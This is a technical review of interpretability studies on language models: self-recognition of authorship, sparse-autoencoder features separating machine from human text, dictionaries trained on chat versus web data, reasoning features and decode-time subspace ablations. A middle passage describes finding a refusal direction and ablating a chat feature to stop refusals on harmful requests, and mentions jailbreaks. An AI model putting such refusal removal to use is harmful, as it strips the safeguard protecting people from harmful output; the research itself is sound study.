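A follow-up study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), comes closer to distinguishing the possible explanations, though it measures the model's answers rather than the rotated centroids. It gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct short texts, including one-sentence news summaries, asked whether the model had written them, and recorded the probability of the answer "Me".

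| Text | Did this model write it? | Surprise | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own summaries at ordinary temperatures | Yes | Low | 0.85–0.88 |
| Its own summaries at temperature 2.5 or above | Yes | High | Much lower |
| Its summaries as a librarian | Yes | Low | 0.89 |
| Its summaries as a pirate | Yes | High | 0.05 |
| Famous passages it had memorised | No | Very low | Near 0 |

The memorised passages show that low surprise isn't enough for the model to identify a text as its own. Having produced the text isn't enough either, since the model rejected the pirate summaries even though the same weights produced them. It also attributed its base version's summaries to itself with high confidence. Its answers seem to depend on whether a text sounds like the Assistant, except for passages it can attribute to someone else.

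Surprise still explains much of the variation between personas. For 22 personas, G. compared the model's entropy on each persona's text under the Assistant prompt with its entropy under that persona's own prompt. The larger the gap, the less often the Assistant claimed the text as its own (a correlation of −0.81). Distinctive style and high entropy occur together in these texts, so the correlation doesn't show which one the model uses.

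G. also held the text fixed and changed only the prompt. The model wrote replies as a detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then read each reply under either the original role prompt or a generic assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, surprise was two to three times higher under the generic prompt, but the gap had narrowed by about the 80th token. The difference therefore reflects how well the replies fit the context.

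These texts could also help explain the rotation. If memorised passages in the assistant's turn produced the rotated directions, low surprise would be the likely cause. If only the base-model summaries did, style would be more likely. It would be harder to test whether the model recognises authorship, because the texts would need to have different authors but match in style, surprise and fit. Researchers could use replies from another model trained to imitate the first. They would then have to show that any remaining difference in hidden states changes the model's answers about who wrote the text.

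Average surprise clearly doesn't capture everything in the hidden states. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, compared models' one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC articles with human ones. They trained a linear classifier on hidden states averaged over each text, and compared it with perplexity, the exponential of average surprise. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen model summary ranks above a randomly chosen human one, so 50% is a coin flip. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

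| What the model reads | Classifier on hidden states | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and summary | 99.99% | 99.19% |
| Summary only | 99.16% | 47.86% |

Without the article and instructions, the model's own summaries were no less surprising than the human ones, yet the classifier could still easily distinguish their hidden states. The difference must come from the wording, and may be only the contrast between BBC house style and chatbot style. The classifier performed about equally well from just after the first layer onward, which fits a difference in wording.

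The wording of a text can even carry traces of an intervention on the model that wrote it. Ardoin and colleagues steered two copies of the same model with different random directions as the copies wrote, then trained a classifier to identify which copy wrote each text, using the hidden states of a model reading it. On long-form answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99.1%. The reading model received only the text from the steered run, so the steering must have affected the choice of words.

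### A direction for claiming authorship

Other researchers have looked for a direction that represents the judgement "I wrote this". In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) first tested whether the model could make that judgement. When shown one text at a time, it distinguished its own writing from human writing with 52% to 66% accuracy on four datasets, significantly above chance on three of them. The base model's accuracy was near 50%.

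Controls suggest that the model was recognizing chatbot text in general. Given pairs of texts, it could tell its own from those written by humans and, on most datasets, by other AI models. But its own texts were often longer. With all texts trimmed to the same length, it could still distinguish its own from human texts more often than chance, but could barely distinguish them from those of other chat models.

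Low perplexity didn't explain the model's choices. On one dataset, always picking the text with lower perplexity would have correctly identified the model's own text over the human text in 99% of pairs. Yet the size of the perplexity difference had almost no correlation with the model's answers.

To find the direction, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts, each with one text by the model and one by a human, for which the model had judged both texts' authorship correctly. They averaged the difference between the model's hidden states for its own text and the human text, then removed components linked to answer words such as "A", "Yes" and "Me". Steering with this direction at layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim or deny writing almost any text. Removing the direction at layer 16 reduced how often the model claimed authorship from about 50% to under 30%, with no effect on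 unrelated questions.

Ackerman and Panickssery also changed the model's answers by adding the direction only to the tokens of the text being judged, and not at the answer position. G. got a different result with an entropy direction in the larger Llama model. Applying it to the tokens before a summary raised the probability that the model would claim to have written human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Applying it only to the summary itself never made the model claim human text, and made it deny writing its own summaries whether the direction was added or subtracted. Both directions control whether the model claims authorship, but only Ackerman and Panickssery's seems to change how the model reads the text itself.

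Their direction naturally responds to something less personal than the word "self" suggests. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were rude or highly technical. In layers 4 to 6, the model's own writing activated the direction more than human writing did, even when the model wasn't asked who wrote the text. This was also true in the base model. In later layers, activation correlated with the model's answer only in the chat model. The early layers may therefore detect a style that post-training rewards, and later layers may use that signal when the model is asked who wrote the text.

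Not every study finds that models can make this judgement. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed earlier results, including one study in which models picked the answer they rated best, regardless of who wrote it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on texts from all ten and concluded that they are incapable of self-recognition. This finding is compatible with Ackerman and Panickssery's length-matched results, because telling ten chatbots apart is much harder than telling a chatbot from a person.

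### Features that separate machine text from human text

SAE features can show which properties of machine-written text a model represents. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) ran human and machine text through Gemma-2-2B and an existing set of SAEs. They summed each feature's activation across each text and used the totals to predict whether a machine had written it. At layer 16, a few individual features distinguished machine text from human text across many domains and many of the models that wrote it.

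Some of these features had labels that didn't suggest this use. The public site Neuronpedia linked feature 3608 to mathematical expressions and feature 4645 to keywords about diabetes. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that strong activation of feature 3608 went with needlessly complex writing, and strong activation of feature 4645 with assertive claims. Because they add activations over every token, a feature that fires weakly throughout a text can score as high as one that fires strongly on a few words. Labels based on the strongest examples would miss this weak but widespread activation. Adding activations also favours longer texts, but they found little overlap between the important features and those sensitive to superficial properties such as length.

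Even the general features don't detect machine authorship as such. They performed worse than chance on text from older models such as Flan and T0, and machine-written student essays and reviews were among the hardest texts to identify. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that detection is easy with a default prompt but difficult when the prompt asks for a different style.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the same model and SAEs in a much larger evaluation. They kept the SAEs unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the features. On one set of unfamiliar texts, the classifier reached an F1 score of 88.9%, against 75.2% for a version of Gemma fine-tuned as a detector. Features learned from general text can therefore distinguish machine text quite well without being retrained.

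Many of the most useful features were shortcuts. Those in the unchanged SAEs included features for HTML attributes and software licence text, which indicate where a document came from more than who wrote it. For academic peer reviews, Dugan and colleagues examined SAEs fitted to the fine-tuned detector. One feature, for double colons after bold section headings, was active in 54,293 GPT-4o reviews and 11 human ones. Another, for "I" at the start of a sentence, was active mostly in human reviews.

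Another model rewrote documents to remove one labeled property at a time, which tested whether the labels described what the classifier used. On peer reviews, the change in the classifier's score correlated strongly with the feature's expected importance (0.69 to 0.81). The correlation was weaker on the broader dataset (0.36 to 0.62), so the labels are less reliable there.

A feature's label can be correct even if the feature fires much more often in one set of texts than in another. The double-colon feature could respond to the same pattern in both sets of reviews, and GPT-4o could produce that pattern more often. Feature 3608 is more worrying because its label describes mathematics, but its activity in machine text seems to follow something else.

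## Features found in existing text and tested on model output

Feature 3608's label no longer seems to fit when the feature is active on machine-written text. A more basic failure could also occur if the whole dictionary described the hidden states from the model's writing badly. Researchers can check for both failures by having the model read machine-written text, because a given text produces the same hidden states whether the model reads it or writes it.

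### Measuring how well a dictionary fits

The simplest check is how closely the SAE rebuilds the hidden states. Explained variance compares its squared error with the error from always guessing the average hidden state $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

The earlier toy SAE rebuilt (2.0, 1.5) as (1.9, 1.4), a squared error of 0.02. If the average state were (1.0, 0.5), guessing that average would give a squared error of 2, so the SAE would explain 99% of the variance at this one token.

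Some reconstruction errors affect the model's predictions more than others. Researchers therefore also replace the hidden state with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and record how much the loss rises. The loss is the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next tokens. If it rises by 0.4 nats, the model gives those tokens, on average, about two thirds of their previous probability.

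A third measure is the share of features that never activate on a sample of text. If many features never activate on a model's replies, much of the dictionary is irrelevant to them. But this measure can't reveal concepts in the replies that the dictionary has no feature for.

To find out whether two dictionaries contain the same features, researchers compare decoder directions by cosine similarity. Here are the similarities for two small dictionaries, A and B:

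| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Both A features resemble B1, so taking the best match for each would count both as shared. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because their similarities total 1.2, compared with 1.0 for pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. The paper counts a pair as shared if its similarity is at least 0.7, so only A1 has a counterpart. The share of features with a counterpart needs a baseline, because two dictionaries trained on identical text from different random starting points also differ, sometimes in most of their features.

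### Web text against chat data

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One used the Pile, a large collection of web pages and other documents, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and various chatbots. They put both kinds of text into the model's chat format, then tested each dictionary on both.

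| Trained on | Tested on | Explained variance | Loss increase | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 0.39 | 57 |
| Pile | Chat | 75.4% | 0.50 | 75 |
| Pile | Pile | 80.8% | 0.28 | 63 |
| Chat | Pile | 74.2% | 0.62 | 71 |

Each dictionary did better on its own kind of text. On chat, though, the Pile dictionary added only 0.11 to a loss increase that was already 0.39 with the right training text. Most of what the Pile dictionary missed on chat, the chat dictionary missed too. (Each figure averages only 20 texts, so small differences may not be reliable.)

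These averages can hide a missing concept. Kissane and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" by taking the average hidden state at the end of harmful requests and subtracting the average at the end of harmless ones. They tried to rebuild this direction from a few features, and needed more than 32 from the Pile dictionary to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary. That chat feature activated at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile dictionary's closest feature activated on words like "bomb" and seemed to represent harm in general. Harmful requests are presumably rare in the Pile, so a dictionary of limited size gains little from a feature for them.

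The chat feature also affected what the model wrote. On 100 harmful requests, ablating it throughout the model prevented more refusals than ablating the Pile feature, and slightly more than ablating the refusal direction. A feature learned from conversations with many different chatbots therefore transferred to the model's own behaviour, at least for refusals in this one very small model.

Kissane and colleagues also trained a dictionary only on users' requests, with no chatbot replies, and it rebuilt the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary did. The topic and style of the requests seem to have been enough for this improvement. This is less surprising given that the refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt, before any reply. They suggest that replies sampled from the model itself might matter for other features, but they didn't test this.

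Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had the same issue with Gemma Scope, their public set of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. They had trained the dictionaries for the chat models on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no chat replies. They suspected that this made the dictionaries worse at detecting harmful intent in prompts, including prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). Retraining on chat data helped, and fine-tuning the old dictionaries on it helped about as much.

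Even so, fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to an ordinary linear probe on the hidden states. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original states. The reconstruction had lost information needed for the task, and better training text only partly fixed this.

Smith and colleagues also warn against judging a dictionary by the average quality of its labels, because some features fire far more often than others. Suppose 99 features have clear labels, each scoring 0.9, and each fires on one token in a thousand, while one more feature has a vague label, scoring 0.4, and fires on every second token. The plain average is about 0.9, but weighting each score by how often the feature fires gives 0.48. Someone reading the active features on a chatbot's reply would mostly see the vague label. How often each feature fires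 depends on the text, so the same labels can be more useful on web pages than on replies.

### Dictionaries learned from the model's own samples

Cho and colleagues come closer to testing how well an SAE's dictionary fits the model's own writing. They suspected that outside text contains material the model never learned, and that an SAE trained on it picks up patterns in the dataset that misrepresent the model. To avoid this, they gave several base models only the start-of-text marker and let them write, collecting around 100 million tokens from most of them. They then trained SAEs on this text and, for comparison, on instruction datasets and web text.

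Their main measure was stability, the share of features that matched between two dictionaries trained on the same text from different random starting points. With Pythia 2.8B, an open base model, stability was 29% for the model's own samples and 13% to 22% for three instruction datasets. Samples from the smaller Pythia 1.4B gave 23%, even though the two models had learned from the same data. The advantage of a model's own samples nearly disappeared on Pythia 1.4B, where its own samples and two of the three instruction datasets all gave about 71%.

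The advantage didn't extend to web text. In four of the five models for which Cho and colleagues made this comparison, the model's own samples gave the least stable dictionary, although some of the differences were tiny. They think web text already covers most of what these models can represent, while the samples cover too little. For example, the first tokens of Gemma 2B's samples covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary.

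Dictionaries trained on the model's own samples did better on other measures. Classifiers built on them did best in 12 of 18 comparisons. In five of seven models, they also had a smaller share of what Cho and colleagues call fake features, which activate on more than 10% of random token sequences. The exceptions were the Pythia models, which had already been trained on that kind of text through the Pile. On Llama 3.1 8B, the loss increase from the dictionary trained on the model's samples varied less across test sets than the increase from one trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

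These results don't show whether the features in the two kinds of dictionary are the same. Testing that would require matching a dictionary from web text against one from the model's samples, and comparing the result with the match between two dictionaries from the same text. Cho and colleagues also tested only base models, not chat or reasoning models, which made the test easier than it would be for a chatbot. A base model given no prompt writes something like a random document from its training data, while a chatbot's replies have a style of their own.

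### A model trained on its own text

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, changed the model as well as the text. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each generation on text written by the one before. They gave a second line of models the same amount of training on real text. They then applied the original model's dictionary to every generation.

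On Pythia, dictionaries of every size and type tested fitted the self-trained models worse and worse compared with the control. On Gemma, the effect varied by layer and was largest in the deepest layer tested. These results don't show that a dictionary fits an unchanged model's output badly, because self-training had changed the weights and the models had deteriorated. By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's.

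Fine-tuning the dictionary largely restored reconstruction on both models. On Pythia, classifiers that used all the features also recovered. Classifiers limited to the best one, two or five features still did worse than in the control, so the information was still present but no longer concentrated in a few features.

Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity penalty. If its decoder columns $W$ are perpendicular unit vectors and a rotation $Q$ turns them into $WQ$, the reconstruction stays the same:

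$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top}=WQQ^{\top}W^{\top}=WW^{\top}$$

The feature activations, however, change from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$. A concept that used to give (1, 0) might now give (0.71, 0.71), so neither feature represents it alone. A real SAE's sparsity penalty discourages this but may not prevent it, and the results on Gemma were mixed. Good reconstruction on model output is therefore weak evidence that the labels still apply, especially given the rotation G. and Lindsey found on a chat model's replies.

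### Whether features fire on new text that fits them

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests individual features without relying on their labels. For each feature, the procedure collects 15 short passages that activate it and gives them to GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten similar passages. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. If the examples all mention watermelons, a new sentence about a watermelon-eating contest should activate the feature too.

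GPT-4.1-mini wrote imitations of passages that activate features in Gemma 2 2B, taken from a dictionary of about a million features. Most of the tested features responded well to the new passages. But of 1,347 that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitations don't explain this. Human judges rated 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature, without knowing that they had failed, and found 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

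Feature absorption is one known cause of such gaps. If a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity penalty favours using only the algebra feature on a passage about algebra. The mathematics feature then does not activate, even though the passage is about mathematics. Larger dictionaries have more of these narrow features, and average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew.

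The figures are probably optimistic, because the test excluded 79% of the features sampled from this dictionary. Some fired too rarely to supply 15 examples. Others often stopped firing when the procedure cut their examples to ten tokens on either side of the activating one. Features that depend on long context would be among those excluded, and they may matter a great deal in a long answer.

In this test, another model writes the passages and Gemma only reads them. The test therefore checks whether the feature transfers to new text, but not whether it is active when Gemma writes. It could easily be adapted to do so by asking Gemma to write about watermelons and checking the feature on the saved tokens.

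### How researchers found reasoning features

Whether a feature transfers from reading to writing matters more for reasoning features than for a watermelon feature, because the reasoning of interest happens while the model writes. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought before they answer, often hesitating and changing direction. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, searched for the features behind this behavior in a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

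Half of their dictionary's training text was chat data, and the other half was R1's reasoning on maths, science, code and puzzles. The dictionary thus learned from text much like what the smaller model writes, although R1 was the author. To choose features, they compared R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that were much more common in the reasoning. The words express uncertainty, reflection or exploration, as "perhaps" and "alternatively" do. Each feature then received a score:

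$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i=s_i^{\mathrm{near}}\,H_i^{\alpha}-s_i^{\mathrm{far}}$$

Here $s_i^{\mathrm{near}}$ is the feature's share of the dictionary's total average activation in a window around the ten words, and $s_i^{\mathrm{far}}$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature responds across the ten words, from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly that evenness affects the score. A feature that responds equally to all ten words has $H_i=1$. One that responds equally to just two has $H_i=\log 2/\log 10\approx 0.30$, and one that responds to a single word has $H_i=0$ and can't score above zero.

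Galichin and colleagues identified 46 features that appeared to represent uncertainty, exploratory thinking or reflection. When they amplified such features while the model wrote, its reasoning grew 14% to 21% longer, and its scores rose by 13.4% on the maths competition AIME 2024, 2.2% on the maths benchmark MATH-500 and 4% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so if that gain is in percentage points, it is about four questions. Galichin and colleagues also report that the features exist only in models with reasoning training.

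Features found in one model's text changed what another model wrote in a useful way. It is less clear that these features represent reasoning, because the score selects features that are active around certain words, and a feature that detects several of those words would also score well. Amplifying such a feature might make the model write "wait" more often, which alone could lengthen the reasoning and give the model more chances to catch a mistake.

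### Testing whether reasoning features follow the wording

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, try to distinguish features that track reasoning from those that track phrases typical of it. By their definition, a genuine reasoning feature must be more active on reasoning than on other text, remain inactive on other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and remain active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its content.

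They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, including the DeepSeek model and dictionary that Galichin and colleagues used. For every combination, they ran written-out reasoning and ordinary Pile text through the model in pieces of 64 tokens and took each feature's highest activation in each piece. They kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between a feature's average highest activations on the two kinds of text, divided by the typical spread.

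The first test was to insert a feature's favourite tokens into Pile text, usually two or three words or a short phrase. If activation rose by $d\ge 0.8$, they called the effect large, with cut-offs of 0.5 for medium and 0.2 for small. Here is how the 100 candidates divided in three of the combinations, all using reasoning about hard maths problems:

| Model and layer | Large | Medium | Small | Little or none |
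|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |

Across all the combinations, 45% to 90% of candidates showed at least a small effect. The upper figure is somewhat inflated because each feature was classed by its strongest response to several kinds of insertion, which makes a small effect easy to reach. The large effects are more convincing. Inserting a few words into unrelated text activated many features that would otherwise have looked like reasoning features.

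The features may still detect more than particular words. A feature that represented a change of mind should respond to "wait", because the word is good evidence of one. Ma and colleagues accept that the wording and the reasoning usually occur together, and they try to separate the two in their second test.

The test used up to 20 features per combination, chosen from those that the insertions had barely affected. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and reworded the original reasoning so that the feature would not activate. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature at more than half of its highest activation on the original reasoning. Reworded reasoning counted as a miss if the activation fell below 5% of that highest value. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find such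 examples.

None of the 248 features passed, and 236 were rated as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal textbook phrasing such as "We are given".

The score of zero out of 248 partly reflects how hard the test is. Gemini was searching for failures, and ordinary features also miss some text that fits them. Running the same procedure on features with uncontroversial labels, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would provide a useful comparison. If those failed nearly as often, the result would reflect SAE features in general more than reasoning. Cutting the text into 64-token pieces may also have removed the context that a real reasoning feature depends on.

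The candidates weren't chosen by ReasonScore either, so the results don't directly refute the claims about the 46 features, but they make it risky to accept those claims based on activation alone.

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with three of its top candidate features. Accuracy went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% on AIME, and from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% on GPQA. They call these changes minimal or harmful. The largest drop, on GPQA, left the model below the 25% it could get by guessing, which suggests that the steering disrupted the model's normal operation. It is hard to tell why steering helped the DeepSeek model but not this one, because both the models and the features differed.

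All of this concerns finished text that the models read. A feature that fires only on or after the word "wait" can't have caused the model to write it, but one that fires just before might have. ReasonScore's window includes tokens on both sides of the word, so it can't distinguish these two cases. Recording when each feature fires in the model's own answers would be an easy way to narrow down the candidates.

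### Why a sparse dictionary may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features that follow wording. They describe a hidden state during reasoning as a fixed cue plus a part that varies with how the reasoning is expressed:

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

The cue direction $v_1$ is always the same, as it might be for a recurring word. The vector $g$ is random, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. Suppose the dictionary has one feature for each direction, so it could represent everything perfectly. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, the best choice is to shrink the activation along each direction by $\lambda/2$, or set it to zero if it was smaller than that.

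Take $a=b=1$, $\lambda=0.4$ and 100 directions for the varying part. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Along each of the other directions, the typical value is only 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, so almost all of them disappear. The theorem limits the share of the varying part's squared length that survives, on average, to

$$\Psi(u)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

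In this example $u=2$, and at most 5.4% remains. If the same variation is spread over 400 directions, $u=4$ and the limit is below 0.01%. The penalty thus preserves the cue and removes nearly everything else, even though the varying part was initially as large as the cue.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the varying part has no simple structure. If a model used one direction whenever it checked a step, a trained dictionary could learn a feature for it, and the penalty would preserve that feature just as it preserves the cue. The dispute is over whether reasoning looks like this inside a model. Ma and colleagues treat the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and it can support little more than that.

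### Features sought in model-written text

A few researchers start from text that models wrote. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) aims to find features that distinguish good reasoning from bad. It uses answers produced during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3, and compares 1,000 answers with rewards of at least 2.0 to 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5. The features come from a dictionary of 16,384 for Llama-3.1-8B.

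Features found in model output can still respond to cues other than the quality of the reasoning. High-reward answers may also be more complete, so a feature that responds to finished solutions could separate them from low-reward answers without representing reasoning quality. Comparing good and bad answers that are equally complete would be a fairer test.

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, use SAE features to study how a model that writes whole books represents narrative structure. They trained the model on about 6,000 public-domain books to write a detailed plan and then the chapters. The training data includes scores from 0 to 100 for properties of each scene, such as action, dialogue and pacing. To compare reading and writing, researchers could find features that track pacing in the human books, score the model's own books in the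 same way, and check whether the same features still track it. Both sets of text would be novels, so they would differ much less in genre than web pages and chatbot replies do.

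## States before the answer and states during it

Shao and colleagues designed DecodeShare to test whether directions found at the end of the prompt still matter once the model has started answering. They removed the directions and measured how much the model's accuracy fell.

### How DecodeShare finds shared directions

The method looks for directions that the model uses during its answers on every task:

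1. Run the model on 128 prompts per task, always taking the most probable next token, and record the hidden state at one layer for every token it writes.
2. Keep the same number of states from each task, and subtract each task's average.
3. Pool the states and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the states vary along each. Keep enough directions to cover 95% of the variance.
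4. Of those, keep only the directions along which the states vary noticeably on every task.
5. Test the model on new questions with these directions removed, but only in decode passes, so that it processes the prompt normally.

Step 4 relies on a usage score, the share of task $t$'s variance that lies along direction $i$:

$$r_{t,i}=\frac{v_{t,i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_{t,j}}$$

Here $v_{t,i}$ is the variance of the task's states along the direction, and $k$ is the number of directions left after step 3. In a toy case with two tasks and three directions, the scores might look like this:

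| Direction | Variance on arithmetic | Score | Variance on trivia | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 |

With a cut-off of 0.2, only direction 1 is shared. The real cut-off is 0.001, because the variance is spread over thousands of directions. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, where hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, step 3 kept 2,989 directions and step 4 kept 109. Scrambled versions of the data gave almost no shared directions, so the overlap between tasks isn't due to chance.

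The count of 109 depends heavily on the cut-off and the choice of tasks, though. A cut-off of 0.0001 gives 2,353 shared directions, and a cut-off of 0.01 gives one. When Shao and colleagues used 13 tasks instead of eight, no direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat passed on all 13, although 35 passed on at least eight. In three other models, between 56 and 122 directions passed on all 13.

The removal in step 5 is the ablation formula from earlier with an adjustable strength $\alpha$:

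$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\,QQ^{\top}h$$

The columns of $Q$ are the shared directions, and $\alpha=1$ removes them completely.

### Where the directions came from and where they were removed

For comparison, Shao and colleagues ran the same analysis on prefill states, taken from the last token of each prompt. They then tested all four combinations of where the directions came from and where they were removed. Every subspace had 48 dimensions. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over seven multiple-choice benchmarks.

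| Directions removed | During decode | During prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from decode states | −19.5 | +0.7 |
| Estimated from prefill states | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Random | +0.3 | 0.0 |

Only one combination lowered accuracy. On QASC, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 13.7%. The exception was StrategyQA, where accuracy rose from 49.6% to 52.8%. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so the intact model was already doing no better than chance, which left little room for accuracy to fall.

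Random directions are a weak control here. PCA picks out directions along which hidden states vary a lot, so removing them changes the state more than removing random ones does. Shao and colleagues therefore added two controls that removed directions outside the shared set and matched the average size of the change. One amplified the removal, and the other removed more directions, needing 1,843 to match 126 shared ones. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, removing the shared directions cut accuracy from 51.7% to 21.7%. Accuracy fell only to 47.8% with the amplified control and rose slightly, to 54.0%, with the larger set, so the size of the change can't explain the damage.

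The contrast between decode and prefill also held in larger and smaller models. In Llama-2-70B, the average score on four benchmarks fell by 34.8 points with the decode-estimated directions and by 1.2 points with the prefill-estimated ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, it fell by 22.9 and 5.0 points, respectively.

### Putting the missing part back

Shao and colleagues then took the questions that the model had answered correctly before the removal and incorrectly after it. They saved the shared component of the hidden state from the intact run and put it back into the damaged run. If $\Pi=QQ^{\top}$, the patched state is

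$$h_{\text{patched}}=h_{\text{damaged}}+\Pi\,(h_{\text{intact}}-h_{\text{damaged}})$$

On the multiple-choice tasks, restoring the component at every decode step recovered all of the lost answers in every model and layer, while restoring everything outside the shared subspace recovered none.

Those two results follow from the arithmetic, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the code works. Both runs process the same tokens, and the removal happens after the layer has computed its state, so the part outside the subspace is identical in both runs and copying it across changes nothing. Restoring the removed part at every step rebuilds the original state exactly.

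Restoring the component only at the first decode step recovered between 65% and 100% of the answers. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a random vector inside the shared subspace recovered 8% of them. The gap was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where patching a random subspace at the same layer recovered half of the answers.

The component didn't even need to come from the same question. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat recovered 75% of the lost answers with its own component and 79% with one from another question. On tasks with written answers, a component from a different step of the same answer also worked nearly as well as the right one. So at this layer the component seems to hold little about the particular answer. It is probably closer to a general condition that later layers need in order to answer at all. (In Qwen's layer 24, a component from another question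 recovered only 25%, so this doesn't hold at every depth.)

This casts doubt on the size of the damage. Step 2 subtracts each task's average before PCA finds the directions, but the removal acts on the whole hidden state, including the average. If the component is nearly constant across answers, removing it leaves later layers with a state unlike those they normally receive. Replacing the component with its average instead of zero would show how much of the damage comes from losing information that varies between answers.

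Other tests suggest what the directions do. When Shao and colleagues applied the logit lens at layer 28, the shared directions favoured newlines, digits and words that set up an answer more than the prefill-estimated directions did. The same was not true of sentiment words. Splitting a 32-dimensional version of the subspace gave similar results. Removing three directions tied to the output tokens did not lower the score, while removing the other 29 lowered it by almost 17 points. A probe on those 29 could easily detect whether the current text contained digits or equation symbols.

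PCA is unlikely to find such directions in states from the last token of a prompt. In a fixed chat format, that token is usually the same for every question and is never a digit in the middle of a calculation. An answer contains digits, line breaks and reasoning steps at different positions. Values along a direction that distinguishes these would vary a lot during the answer and hardly at all at the end of the prompt, whatever kind of pass computed the states.

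### Testing the claim about prefill

Shao and colleagues conclude that directions must come from decode states to affect decisions during decode. The type of pass can't explain their result, so it must be due to which tokens they compared.

The two sources also differed in the number of states: the last prompt tokens gave 1,024 (128 prompts on each of eight tasks), and the answers gave about 18,560. PCA therefore can't find more than about a thousand directions in the prefill states. To cover 95% of the variance, it needed 456 directions for the prefill states and 2,961 for the states from all decode steps. When Shao and colleagues took only one fixed decode step from each answer, PCA needed 644 directions, so most of the difference in subspace size comes from using many positions. They report no removal test for the one-step subspace, which would have been a fairer match for the prefill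 subspace.

They also report an average angle of about 80 degrees between the two shared subspaces, compared with about 85 degrees for two random 48-dimensional subspaces of this space. But different wording from the same model can also produce a large angle, even when all the states come from decode. When the model sampled its answers at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.3, the shared subspace at three layers differed by 57 to 71 degrees from the one found when it chose the most probable tokens.

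The model doesn't write anything in the main accuracy measure. The software appends each answer option to the prompt, feeds the tokens in one at a time in decode passes (teacher forcing), and picks the option with the highest probability. The damage on multiple-choice tasks therefore shows that the directions matter when the model processes supplied answers, which is closer to reading than to writing.

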